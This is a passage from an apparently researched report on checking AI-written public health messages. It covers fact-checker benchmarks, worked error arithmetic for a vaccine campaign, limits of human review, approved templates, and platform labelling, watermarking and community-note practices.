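All of these tests used written text, and most used single claims. Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested models on health videos in *RELIANCE*. In January 2025, they collected the top six TikTok results for each of 56 questions about pregnancy and the period around it. Clinicians reviewed transcripts of the 336 videos and labelled 409 passages for accuracy and harm. They judged about 30% of the passages inaccurate and about 16% harmful. Some inaccurate claims are harmless, such as telling a pregnant woman that vegetables will make her baby smarter, but selling her a "fertility cocktail" can do harm.

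The researchers then asked four models either to verify a particular claim or to decide whether a video contained anything inaccurate. The models typically performed about 15% worse on whole videos. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the smallest drop and judged 84.2% of the videos correctly. This supports splitting a message into separate claims before checking it, as long as the program keeps each claim together with its conditions and exceptions.

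Balloli and colleagues also tested moderation software, which screens text for harmful content such as violence. One program flagged the question "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence. An agency that used such a filter to check facts could block a useful post about a baby's movements.

A high score may only reflect the mix of true and false items in a test, so the table compares the best results with those of a program that gives every item the same verdict.

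| Test | Measure | Best result | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ-7b claims (Barone and colleagues) | F1 | 95.2 | 90.3 |
| HealthFC claims with a clear answer (Wang and colleagues) | Correct verdicts | 77.4% | 61.8% |
| Claims from a Chinese fact-checking site (Tan and colleagues) | Correct verdicts | 87.3% | 74.9% |
| Chinese medical texts (He and colleagues) | F1 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
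| TikTok videos (Balloli and colleagues) | Correct verdicts | 84.2% | 59.4% |
| Snippets of medical answers (Iqbal and colleagues) | F1 for false snippets | 43.1 | 23.9 |

The test in the last row is the closest to a health agency's task, because its snippets came from full answers to medical questions and most were true. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored only 43.1. Newer models may do better, but their developers would need to show this on text in which errors are rare.

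### Why the source of the evidence matters

A checker that can search the whole web may still not find the page it needs. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared web search with a prepared collection of evidence. The study tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated on a six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The claims were political, so the scores don't transfer directly to health.

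Models that answered from memory did poorly, with F1 scores of roughly 10 to 30. Versions designed to reason in steps scored only about 6 points higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 50 points but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models.

The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, which raised F1 by an average of 233%. GPT-4o's F1 reached 90. The software that searched the summaries put the right one among its top three results for 96% of the claims. When GPT-4o searched the web instead, it linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in only 46% of its answers, although PolitiFact had published one for every claim.

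This comparison favours the curated collection because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the models often only had to find and copy the answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can apply a published verdict, but weak evidence that it can reach one from raw material. It also did not test new rumours, which nobody has summarised yet.

Health studies suggest that good sources help only if they address the claim. Models tested by He and colleagues did better when given verified medical texts, but these came from the same collection as the test. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge HealthFC claims using CER's method of searching PubMed, it got 54.1% right, compared with 60.9% when it had no evidence. An agent that searched Google got 74.0% right. PubMed's papers are generally more reliable than web pages, but a paper on how a vaccine affects immune cells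 doesn't show whether a 55-year-old can have it.

Iqbal and colleagues also found that letting GPT-5.4 search the web and PubMed barely changed its score when it had to judge nearly every snippet. The search was more useful for deciding when to withhold a verdict. When the researchers counted only verdicts the model was at least 90% confident in, its F1 on the final test rose from 49.1 to 55.2, but this left 39% of the snippets without a verdict.

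For the shingles post, the best evidence would be the department's own current guidance, divided into short statements about who can have the vaccine, when and where. Staff would have to remove old versions, since a checker that finds both 50 and 65 as the eligible age may use either. The checker could then compare most routine claims with these statements and refer any unmatched claims to a person.

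### Ten thousand messages

Whether checked messages are safe enough to release depends on both the checker's accuracy and how often the writing software is wrong. Suppose the software writes 10,000 messages, each with four claims like those in the shingles post, and that each claim has a 99% chance of being right, with errors independent of each other. The chance that all four claims in a message are right is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 96%, so about 400 messages contain at least one error.

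Suppose the checker flags 85% of false messages (its sensitivity) and lets through 90% of correct ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with an error | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Correct messages | 960 | 8,640 | 9,600 |
| Total | 1,300 | 8,700 | 10,000 |

If the department holds back every message the checker flags, the share of released messages with an error falls from 4% to about 0.7%, but 60 false messages still go out. Only about 26% of the flags are right, because correct messages far outnumber false ones. Staff would have to examine 1,300 flagged messages to find 340 errors.

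Raising specificity to 99% would reduce that work, because the checker would wrongly flag 96 messages instead of 960, and 78% of its flags would be right. With 95% sensitivity, 20 false messages would reach the public instead of 60.

If the software that writes the messages improves, fewer messages contain errors, but a smaller share of the checker's flags are right. If each claim had a 99.9% chance of being right, about 40 of the 10,000 messages would contain an error. The original checker would catch 34 of them and miss 6, but it would also flag 996 correct messages. About 3% of its flags would be right, and a reviewer who kept finding nothing wrong might stop looking carefully.

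These figures apply to whole messages, while developers often report accuracy for single claims. A checker that flags 10% of true claims would hold back about 34% of correct four-claim messages, because one flagged claim is enough to stop a message. In this example, it would hold back about 3,300 correct messages. To pass 90% of correct messages, it must pass about 97.4% of true claims.

The assumed checker, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, is also better than those in the hardest tests. On Iqbal and colleagues' snippets, about 13.6% of which were false, it would have an F1 of about 68, well above GPT-5.4's 43.1. A department should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity on its own messages before it relies on a calculation like this one. Staff could plant errors in 3,000 messages to estimate sensitivity closely, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the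 ones the department's software makes.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

A checker is more likely to miss some kinds of error than others, especially if it has the same gaps in knowledge as the writer, but the calculation assumes it is equally likely to catch them all. Suppose half of the 400 false messages come from an outdated file that both the writer and the checker consult. The checker would approve all 200 of these and catch 170 of the other 200, so 230 false messages would go out. About 2.6% of the released messages would be false, instead of 0.7%.

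Checking a message with a different model from the one that wrote it may help. Balloli and colleagues found that models differed considerably in which passages they flagged as inaccurate, so one may catch an error that another misses. But different models can learn the same popular myth from the web, and no model can correct an outdated file if that file is its only evidence, so a department needs to check the evidence separately.

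Errors may not be independent. A wrong age limit in a shared file could put the same mistake in all 10,000 messages, even if the software usually checks 99% of claims correctly.

The calculation also treats every message as either right or wrong. Experts may disagree, and two official bodies may recommend different screening ages. A checker that has only one body's document would mark the other body's advice as false. Reporting the disagreement would be more useful, because the department could then decide which advice to follow and explain why.

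Guidance can also change between the check and the release. The department can record which statement supported each claim, so that when a statement changes, the software can recheck every scheduled post that relies on it.

To find omissions, the software would check whether the post contains everything that the guidance requires. Someone has to list the required points for each subject. For the shingles vaccine, they might include the starting age, the number of doses and the advice about fever. This check would catch a deleted warning that factual precision misses, because factual precision measures only whether the guidance supports the claims in the post.

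A checker that reads only the message also can't tell when sound general advice is wrong for its recipient. In Iqbal and colleagues' answers, 124 snippets (4.9%) received one verdict as general statements and a different one when applied to the particular patient.

A text checker can miss errors in pictures and video. For example, it would pass an accurate caption about an injected vaccine even if the AI-generated picture beside it showed a nasal spray. Balloli and colleagues used software to turn speech, on-screen text and visual effects into transcripts, but a transcript can contain mistakes or leave out the detail that misleads people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that BioCheck Agent handles only isolated claims and can't yet check claims in social media posts, images or videos.

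### Approved templates

A department can avoid many of these errors by using templates instead of having a model compose each post. Staff can approve a template with gaps, such as "The [vaccine] is free for people aged [age] and over. You need [number] doses." Ordinary software then fills the gaps from a table of official statements. It can't invent a side effect or drop a condition, because it doesn't compose any sentences.

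Templates also make checking much easier. A program can confirm that the age in the post matches the age in the table by comparing two numbers, without interpreting language. If the copying works, any remaining error is in the table, the template, or the choice of which template to send to whom. Staff can check the table and templates before the campaign starts, and test the selection rules on sample recipients.

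This could greatly reduce how much a reviewer has to read. For the advisory with 960 versions described earlier, the department could write one statement for each of the five age groups and one for each of the six medical conditions. That makes 11 statements, or 88 in eight languages. At two minutes each, a reviewer could read them in just under three hours, compared with 32 hours for the full set. The reviewer would also have to test combinations, because a statement that people over 50 need two doses might contradict one that people with a certain condition need three.

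An error in the table would reach everyone who received a statement based on it. A model writing 10,000 messages freely might give the wrong age in 100 of them, while a wrong age in the table could appear in all 10,000. But the department would have only one number to check and correct, and it would know which messages had used that number. When errors are scattered through freely written messages, they are harder to find, and the affected messages are harder to recall.

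The main drawback of templates is that they are inflexible. They can't respond to a rumour that started this morning or address one parent's particular worry about a vaccine. Repeated wording may also bore people who see several posts. A clinic reminder needs only a few facts, so free-form writing would add risk with little benefit. A reply to an unusual question needs more freedom, so an agency might accept a slower check by a person.

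A middle option is to let a language model choose from a fixed set of official statements without changing them. The model could still choose the wrong one. In the UK Health Security Agency's test, the best search software ranked the right passage first for only 80% of questions, so a chatbot that always returned the top result could give a correct statement that answered a different question. This risk is smaller for planned posts because staff can choose the statement themselves.

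A model could also write a friendly opening and leave the official statements untouched. The department would still have to check the opening, because even a few words can change the meaning of the message. For example, putting "Good news for over-65s!" above a correct statement that the vaccine is free from age 50 would repeat the original error.

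## What does human review catch, and can it keep up?

In the example of 10,000 messages, the checker flagged 1,300 and passed 8,700, including 60 with errors. The health department now needs people to decide which messages to release. Official guidance consistently calls for human review, but in the experiments most similar to this task, doctors missed roughly half to three-quarters of the errors in the text they were checking.

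### Who checks and who signs

In September 2025, the Public Health Communications Collaborative (PHCC), which supplies messages and training to American health communicators, held a webinar on using AI. One presentation in PHCC's *AI in Action* contained a six-part rubric whose initials spell HEALTH. "Human review" means a named person signs off on the message, and "evidence" means staff can trace its claims to sources they trust. The other four parts cover plain language and cultural fit, translation, disclosure of AI use, and possible harm to communities.

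CDC's *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health*, a nonbinding guide for state and local agencies, recommends checking every output for accuracy, completeness and made-up content, confirming that citations are valid, and making one person accountable for the final product. It lists a lack of capacity for human review as a reason to hold off on using AI. It also reports that local health departments consistently send AI drafts of advisories and social media posts through their usual communication and leadership reviews.

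The CDC also uses AI for some of its web pages, posts and fact sheets, and says its experts review these "in every case" before use. PAHO, the World Health Organization's regional office for the Americas, recommends that people review and approve everything AI writes. *AI helpful, but must be used cautiously* (McGill, 2025) describes a checklist from the National Public Health Information Coalition on which users confirm that AI-generated content has accurate citations.

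HIV.gov, the US government's website on HIV, labels its AI content with watermarks, hashtags or notes such as "Developed by AI, reviewed by Humans". *HIV.gov's Use of Generative AI* (2023) reports that some of the team used AI to edit the announcement itself. The result read so smoothly that a colleague told them to post it, but staff re-read and revised it anyway. The announcement doesn't mention their finding any factual errors, so the story is better evidence of the temptation to skip review than of what review achieves.

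According to *HIV.gov Mission and Team* (updated November 2026), AI content goes through a review consistent with the one for other content. That may not be enough, because an AI draft has no human author who can explain a doubtful figure.

Most guidance on AI in medicine asks for people to oversee the software, but *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that it seldom explains at what stage they should step in or how anyone could measure whether their oversight helps. The HEALTH rubric leaves similar decisions to the agency. A county health department that adopted it would still have to choose reviewers who are qualified to check each part of a message, and give them something to check it against. It might divide the work like this:

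| Part of the message | Reviewer | What the reviewer compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Ages, doses and warnings | Immunisation nurse | Guidance in force on the day of release |
| Address, phone number and price | Clinic manager | The clinic's current records |
| References and links | Communications officer | The cited work itself |
| Wording and pictures | People from the intended audience | What they take the message to mean |

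One named person would sign after the others had finished, and record which version of the guidance they used.

### How many errors reviewers catch

In the most relevant experiment, a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and had primary care doctors review the drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions.

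Reviewers have done better in some other tasks:

| Reviewers and task | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Primary care doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients | About 25% to 33% |
| Clinicians reading a text with its source alongside | 50.4% of omissions |
| Clinicians editing AI summaries with the help of software flags | 56% of made-up sentences |
| Radiologists looking for missing words in reports | 61.8% on average |

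The radiologists' task was easier because a missing word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense. Even so, individual results ranged from 42% to 92%, so a department's catch rate may depend heavily on who is reviewing. Fox and colleagues treat the 50.4% as an optimistic upper limit.

The figure for software flags comes from *CARE* (2026), a small randomised study of a program that marks likely omissions and made-up sentences in medical summaries. Clinicians saw the flags on only some documents. With the flags, they still left 44% of the made-up sentences unchanged. The flags covered 56.7% of the real omissions, and clinicians found another 22.3% on their own. But the combined total of 79% counts every correct flag as a success, whether or not the clinician agreed with it. The improvement in what clinicians found on their own was not statistically significant.

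Researchers can calculate a catch rate only if they know where all the errors are. Otherwise, a low error count may mean that the text is good or that the reviewers missed errors. Fox and colleagues cite a five-country study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The software may have raised many false alarms, the clinicians may have overlooked real errors, or both. An agency that reports finding few errors in its AI messages faces the same uncertainty.

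### Trust in the draft

Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, may explain some of these misses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

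So experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The figures may not apply to health messages, because the radiologists were judging images, and a suggestion can sway someone more when the right answer is hard to see. A reviewer with the guidance open can check in a few seconds whether a vaccine is recommended from age 50 or 65, but a fluent draft gives them little reason to check. According to the review, nobody has directly tested whether fluent AI text makes automation bias worse.

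A survey at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, suggests that people often don't check AI output line by line. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026), 56 health professionals who used AI at least weekly for documents such as discharge letters said they checked, on average, 70.3% of its output this way before adding it to a patient's record. Almost two-thirds of them had come across an error that could have affected a patient.

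Respondents who trusted AI more checked less of its output. Those who had encountered a serious error checked 74.1% of it, compared with 63.5% among those who had not. Seeing an error may make people more careful, but careful people are also more likely to notice errors, and the survey can't separate these explanations. It also relied on self-reported habits, and some respondents may have skimmed only the documents where an error would matter least.

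The share of errors caught can be much lower than the share of messages checked. If reviewers closely read 70% of messages, catch half of the errors in those, and catch none in the rest, they catch only 35% of errors overall.

### From clinicians to communications staff

None of the catch rates above comes from communications staff at a health agency. The Romanian survey included 20 public health specialists, but only six of them used AI regularly, and it did not test whether anyone could find errors.

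Communications staff are better placed than the doctors to catch omissions. A doctor may have to read a patient's whole record to find what is missing from a summary of the patient's care. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) argues that this defeats the purpose of using AI to save time, so omissions are likely to go unnoticed. A vaccine post has a much shorter source, and a reviewer can check the post against the same list of required points that a software checker would use.

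Such a list may help more than telling reviewers to look for omissions. Fox and colleagues found that language models judging clinical notes did little better than chance at detecting missing facts. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the source and then checked the note for each one. Even so, the better of the two methods detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. The study tested only software, and the doctors in Biro's simulation were no worse at catching omissions than other errors, so it is plausible but unproven that a list would help human reviewers.

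The main disadvantage of communications staff is that they usually know less medicine. A doctor may sense that a dose of folic acid is a thousand times too high before looking it up. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* raises a similar concern that an author who knows a subject only superficially could be satisfied with fluent English and suitable citations and miss a subtle clinical error. The article bases this on a single hypothetical scenario, but it is still a good reason for a nurse or doctor to check the medical claims and for communications staff to check the rest.

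Reviewers of large campaigns also face repetition, which the doctors didn't. A doctor's replies concern different patients with different problems, whereas a campaign reviewer may read hundreds of versions of the same vaccine reminder. By the two-hundredth, the reviewer knows what the sentence about age should say and may stop reading it closely enough to notice an error.

### The value of a signature

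People can find problems that a checker can't. A nurse who knows that a committee lowered a vaccine's starting age last month will realise that the department's file is out of date, even if the message matches it. People from the intended audience can also notice things that a nurse would miss. In *Co‐Designing AI‐Generated Vaping Awareness Materials With Adolescents and Young Adults*, Sun, Chan and colleagues (2025) showed ten Australians aged 13 to 20 posters and posts drawn from 120 that AI had produced with little human input. The participants objected to pictures that didn't match the text, vapes unlike any that teenagers use, and wording that sounded like their parents. One picture made the message look like an advert about driving.

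The young people judged whether the materials would discourage teenagers from vaping, so the study doesn't show that they would catch a medical error. It does show why one reviewer, however expert, isn't enough. The researchers used this feedback to revise the materials, which fixed most of the visual problems, but some of the language still seemed unnatural to young adults.

Human review may be unreliable because approval can become a formality. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, which tested AI-drafted letters explaining cancer treatment options, acknowledges that its procedure assumes doctors will detect every critical error before a letter goes out. Doctors may miss errors because they are busy or trust automated output too much (automation bias). A developer may also accept an imperfect model because a reviewer will check its output, while the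 reviewer approves that output quickly because the developer has tested the model.

Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* quotes a researcher, Bitterman, who calls human involvement "an essential safety step" but not a complete solution. A reviewer with the right source and enough time can catch errors that nothing else will, but a signature doesn't prove that the reviewer had either. If the department's records show that one person approved all 1,300 flagged messages in four hours, that person spent an average of 11 seconds on each and can't have checked the claims against a source.

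### Reading ten thousand messages

If a reviewer needs four minutes for each message, or one minute for each of its four claims, reading all 10,000 would take about 667 hours, or nearly 17 weeks of full-time work for one person. A reminder about winter flu vaccines would be useless by then. Reading only the 1,300 flagged messages would take about 87 hours, or just over two weeks.

If reviewers catch 70% of errors and read every message, 120 of the 400 false messages still go out. If they read only the flagged messages, 162 go out, including 102 that they miss among the 340 flagged false messages and 60 that the checker passed. Measured catch rates are lower than 70%, so the table also includes 50%, close to the result for clinicians who had the source alongside, and 30%, close to the result for doctors reviewing replies to patients.

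| Share of errors reviewers catch | False messages released after reading all 10,000 (667 hours) | False messages released after reading the 1,300 flagged (87 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 162 |
| 50% | 200 | 230 |
| 30% | 280 | 298 |

Reading every message takes 580 hours more than reading only the flagged ones. The extra reading stops another 42 false messages if reviewers catch 70% of errors, which is about 14 hours per message stopped, but only 18 if they catch 30%, or about 32 hours each. The department would probably gain more by improving how its reviewers work than by having them read more.

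Weak reviewers can increase the number of false messages released. If the department held back all 1,300 flagged messages, only 60 false ones would go out. Reviewers who catch 30% of errors would wrongly approve another 238, but they would also release the 960 correct messages that the checker flagged by mistake. For routine reminders, the department could avoid this trade-off by replacing every flagged message with an approved template.

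These figures assume that reviewers catch the same share of errors whether they read every message or only the flagged ones. They may catch a smaller share when reading everything, because only 4% of all messages contain an error, compared with 26% of flagged ones, and attention tends to drift when errors are rare. The 60 errors that the checker missed may also be harder for people to spot.

The 87-hour estimate may also be too low, because reviewers have to correct the errors they find. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in pilots of AI-drafted replies needed to edit nearly all the drafts they used. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations. Patient Care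 Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors would find 238 among the flagged messages. If each takes ten minutes to correct and recheck, the total rises from 87 hours to about 126.

AI saves the most time overall when a single product takes a long time to make and a short time to check. HIV.gov estimated that AI cut the work on a weekly summary video from five hours to just over two, which leaves plenty of time for a careful review. A short post takes a person a few minutes to write, so checking thousands of AI versions can take longer than the writing would have.

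### Choosing what to read

A department that can't read every message can start with those that could do the most harm. PAHO (2026) uses this principle in AI-GUARD, a tool that sorts public health AI projects into risk tiers and sets how thoroughly to assess each tier. AI-GUARD assesses whole projects, but a department could sort messages in a similar way. The department might require a nurse to read every message about doses, stopping a medicine or who should avoid a vaccine, and only sample those about clinic opening hours.

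Suppose 870 of the 8,700 messages that the checker passed are in the high-risk group. Reading them would take another 58 hours. If errors are spread evenly, the group contains about six errors, and a reviewer who catches 70% will find about four. Spending 58 hours to find four errors is hard to justify if they are misspelt street names, but worthwhile if they are wrong doses for children.

Staff should sort posts by subject, not by how alarming the text looks. A post recommending potassium-based salt substitutes may seem harmless because the model left out the warning about kidney disease. If the department classes every post about salt substitutes as high-risk, a nurse will see this one.

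Reviewers could also save time by approving a master message before the software makes any variants. A nurse, a communications officer and a few people from the audience could spend an hour on one vaccine reminder, but not on each of 10,000 variants. The software could then reword the reminder for different groups. Reviewers would compare each variant with the master, and a simple program could highlight any number, age or date that had changed.

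Unlike a template, a master message lets the model choose new words, so a variant can still omit a condition or imply something false. Reviewers would need to read at least a sample of variants for every language and audience. They would also need to check the master especially carefully, since any error they missed could appear in every version.

### Second readers and planted errors

Two people who review the same message without seeing each other's verdict will catch more errors than one reviewer would. If each independently catches 70% of errors, both miss only 9%, so 36 of the 400 false messages go out instead of 120. Double review of the whole campaign would take 1,333 hours, so it makes more sense for the master message and the high-risk group.

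The calculation fails if both people miss the same errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* makes this point about doctors and AI, arguing that a second reader improves safety only by catching errors the first one misses. Suppose 40% of errors are obvious and each reader spots three-quarters of those, while the other 60% are too subtle for either. Each reader then catches 30% of all errors, and together they catch 37.5%, compared with 51% if their misses were independent. A second communications officer would add little in that case, but a pharmacist might recognise some of the subtle errors.

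Readers will also disagree with each other. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether errors flagged by software were genuine, and their agreement was only fair. The department should decide in advance what happens when one reader approves a message and the other doesn't. Holding the message until someone checks the guidance is safer than letting the more senior reader decide.

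A department can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors among the messages they read, much as Biro and colleagues did. If reviewers find 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 60% and 78%. Reading those 100 messages takes less than seven hours. The errors should include missing warnings and outdated ages as well as wrong numbers. The software must block the planted messages from release even if a reviewer approves them.

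Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, because they know there is always something to find. The Romanian survey offers some indirect support, since people who had encountered an error reported checking more. But reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones, so staff should base new planted errors on mistakes the software has actually made.

### What a clean sample shows

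Before releasing the remaining messages, the department can read a random sample to estimate how many contain errors. If a sample of 300 has no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 1%. In general, when a sample has no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. This works because if 1% of messages contained errors, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.

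Reading 300 messages takes 20 hours. The result is reassuring for clinic reminders, but the error rate could still be just under 1%, or nearly 100 false messages in 10,000. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the department would need to read 3,000 messages and find no errors, which would take 200 hours.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they catch only 30% of errors, finding none in 300 messages shows only that the true error rate is probably below about 3.3%. Reviewers should therefore read a sample much more carefully than they could read a whole campaign. They should have the guidance beside them, and a second person should repeat the check.

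A sample can also miss a problem in one group. If the 300 messages are divided equally among eight languages, each language has only 37 or 38. Even if reviewers find no errors in the Vietnamese messages, their true error rate could still be as high as about 8%. A department worried about its translations needs a separate sample for each language and reviewers who can read that language.

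## What do platforms and laws require, and who answers for a false message?

A seller who makes a video with an invented cardiologist won't ask a nurse or fact-checker to review it before posting. The platform is the first to check the video, often after people have started watching, and regulators and courts usually act even later.

### The rules on four platforms

None of the main platforms bans every false health claim. Each sets a threshold of harm or leaves most corrections to users.

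| Platform | Health claims | AI content |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Bans misinformation that could cause significant harm (May 2026) | Requires a clear label on realistic people or scenes (September 2026) |
| YouTube | Bans claims that contradict local health authorities and risk serious harm (June 2026) | Has required creators to disclose realistic AI content since March 2024 |
| Facebook and Instagram | Remove claims likely to contribute to imminent physical harm (2025); users' notes add context to other posts | Have carried "AI info" labels since 2024 |
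| X | Stopped enforcing its COVID-19 rule in November 2022; users' notes add context | Has had a rule against harmful, deceptive synthetic media since 2020 |

TikTok bans harmful misinformation, including misleading AI content, whatever the poster intended. It quoted this rule in a removal notice recorded in the EU's database of moderation decisions (DSA Transparency Database, *Statement of reason details*, 2026). Its rule on labelling AI-generated content is archived in ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*. An older version of TikTok's guidelines, *Integrity and Authenticity* (March 2023), banned misleading statements about vaccines but exempted "simply inaccurate information and myths".

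YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* bans specific content, including claims that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism and videos that promote coffee enemas for cancer. A first violation usually brings a warning, though YouTube can close a channel devoted to such content. The policy follows the guidance of local health authorities, so any mistakes in that guidance carry over. YouTube says its updates may lag behind changes in the guidance.

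The beetroot capsule video would break TikTok's labelling rule if it carried no AI label. Its health claim is less certain to break a rule, because a moderator would have to decide that a useless capsule could cause significant harm. The health department's post with the wrong vaccine age probably would not break any platform's rules, although it could lead thousands of people to miss a vaccine.

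### Enforcement

The accounts with AI doctors that Science Feedback found on TikTok in February 2026 generally had no AI labels. Some impersonated real doctors, including two orthopaedic surgeons who had already warned their podcast's followers about the fakes. After Science Feedback sent TikTok its list, TikTok removed the accounts that broke its impersonation rule, but false health claims alone did not lead to removal.

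TikTok told Science Feedback that, of the harmful misinformation it removed in the third quarter of 2025, it had found more than 98% before anyone reported it. This percentage excludes misinformation that TikTok didn't remove. If TikTok removed 100 false videos, found 98 of them before anyone reported them, and left 900 others online, the figure would still be 98%.

In July 2026, TikTok announced a test of better ways to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam on medical topics, politics and finance. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (2026) notes that TikTok did not explain which accounts would qualify or what would happen to them.

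Stricter enforcement can also remove accurate content. *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (Full Fact, 2026) describes how TikTok removed a video in which a Full Fact fact-checker gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok classed the video as "violent and criminal behaviour" and rejected an appeal.

Platforms also fail to label much of the AI content they have promised to label. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. In March 2026 it repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 14% (15 of 105 images). Indicator reported that only Instagram had not improved.

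These audits used tools from large companies that have promised to mark their output. Platforms would probably label a seller's posts even less often if the seller used software that adds no mark.

### Marks in the file

Platforms can recognise AI content more easily if the software that made it leaves a mark. One method, Content Credentials, attaches a record of how a file was made and edited. Another is a watermark, a pattern in the image, sound or text that people don't notice but software can detect.

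Content Credentials, the record attached to a file to show how it was made, are easy to lose. TikTok acknowledges in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) that labels based on them can disappear when someone edits a video elsewhere or uploads it again. Platforms can also discard them. In a 2025 *Washington Post* test reproduced by the AI Incident Database, none of the platforms tested kept a video's Content Credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

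A platform may also look for the wrong kind of record. Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. IPTC, a standards body for news media, explains that Meta AI uses a field in the file that the other three platforms don't check.

Watermarks are harder to remove, but each company's detector usually recognises only its own. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, points out that users therefore need several tools. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* that TikTok released a detector in November 2026 that anyone can use to check an image or video. It looks only for the watermark from TikTok's own AI features. In August 2026 Indicator found detectors for only six of thirteen AI companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

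Text can carry a watermark too. According to Seer Interactive's *Google Is Not Going to Stop Ranking Your Claude-Assisted Content*, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it was watermarking text from its Claude models worldwide. When two words would work equally well, the model uses a hidden key instead of a random number to choose between them. Software with the key can then test whether a text's word choices match the key more often than chance would explain.

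Watermarking works better for long texts than for social media posts. If a short post contains ten choices between two equally good words, a human writer would match the watermark's key on all ten by chance about once in 1,024 posts. A detector that checked a million human posts would therefore wrongly flag nearly 1,000. With 40 such choices, a chance match on all of them would be almost impossible. Even then, a seller can reword the text or use a downloaded model with no watermark.

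### Correction after posting

If a false post gets past the platform, a correction can still reach some readers. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by about 25%.

Meta nevertheless announced in January 2025 that it would end its partnership with fact-checkers in the United States, though it still used them elsewhere at the time. Meta's *Community Notes* describes the replacement, in which users write notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and it appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

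Few community notes are published. By September 2025, users had written 15,000 notes on Meta's platforms, and Meta had published 900 of them, according to *Public comment by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network on community notes* (2025). On X, where the system is older, users proposed 325,000 notes in the same six months, and 8.7% were published, Indicator reports.

Notes also miss many claims that professionals have already debunked. Indicator examined Instagram posts fact-checked by the US bureau of the news agency AFP since April 2025, and found notes on 3.0% of them. The rate on X was 20.5%. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines. Notes can also appear late. Columbia Journalism Review describes one that appeared twelve days after a misleading vaccine post by an account with more than 130,000 followers.

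Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, measured the delay for 30,791 English notes on health posts on X. The first note was submitted a median of 10.4 hours after the post, and the first verdict on its helpfulness came a median of 7.2 hours later. They add the two to get 17.6 hours, but the sum of two medians only approximates the median total wait. It also excludes the 87.9% of notes that never got enough ratings for a verdict. Raters found 2,971 notes helpful, so only about one in ten qualified to appear.

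### Notes written by AI

Wu and colleagues then tested whether language models could write better notes. In one version, a person supplied the sources and the model wrote the note. In the other, the model also searched the web and chose the sources. The researchers tested 15 models on 1,268 old posts, half with a note that raters had found helpful and half with one they had not.

A note passed if its sources were relevant, it represented them correctly, and it helped readers judge the post. Notes that OpenAI's o3 wrote alone passed 81.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the human notes. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because raters had already rejected half of the human notes. On posts where raters had found the human notes helpful, o3's notes passed 92.1% of the time and the human notes 73.2%. Some small models did worse than people.

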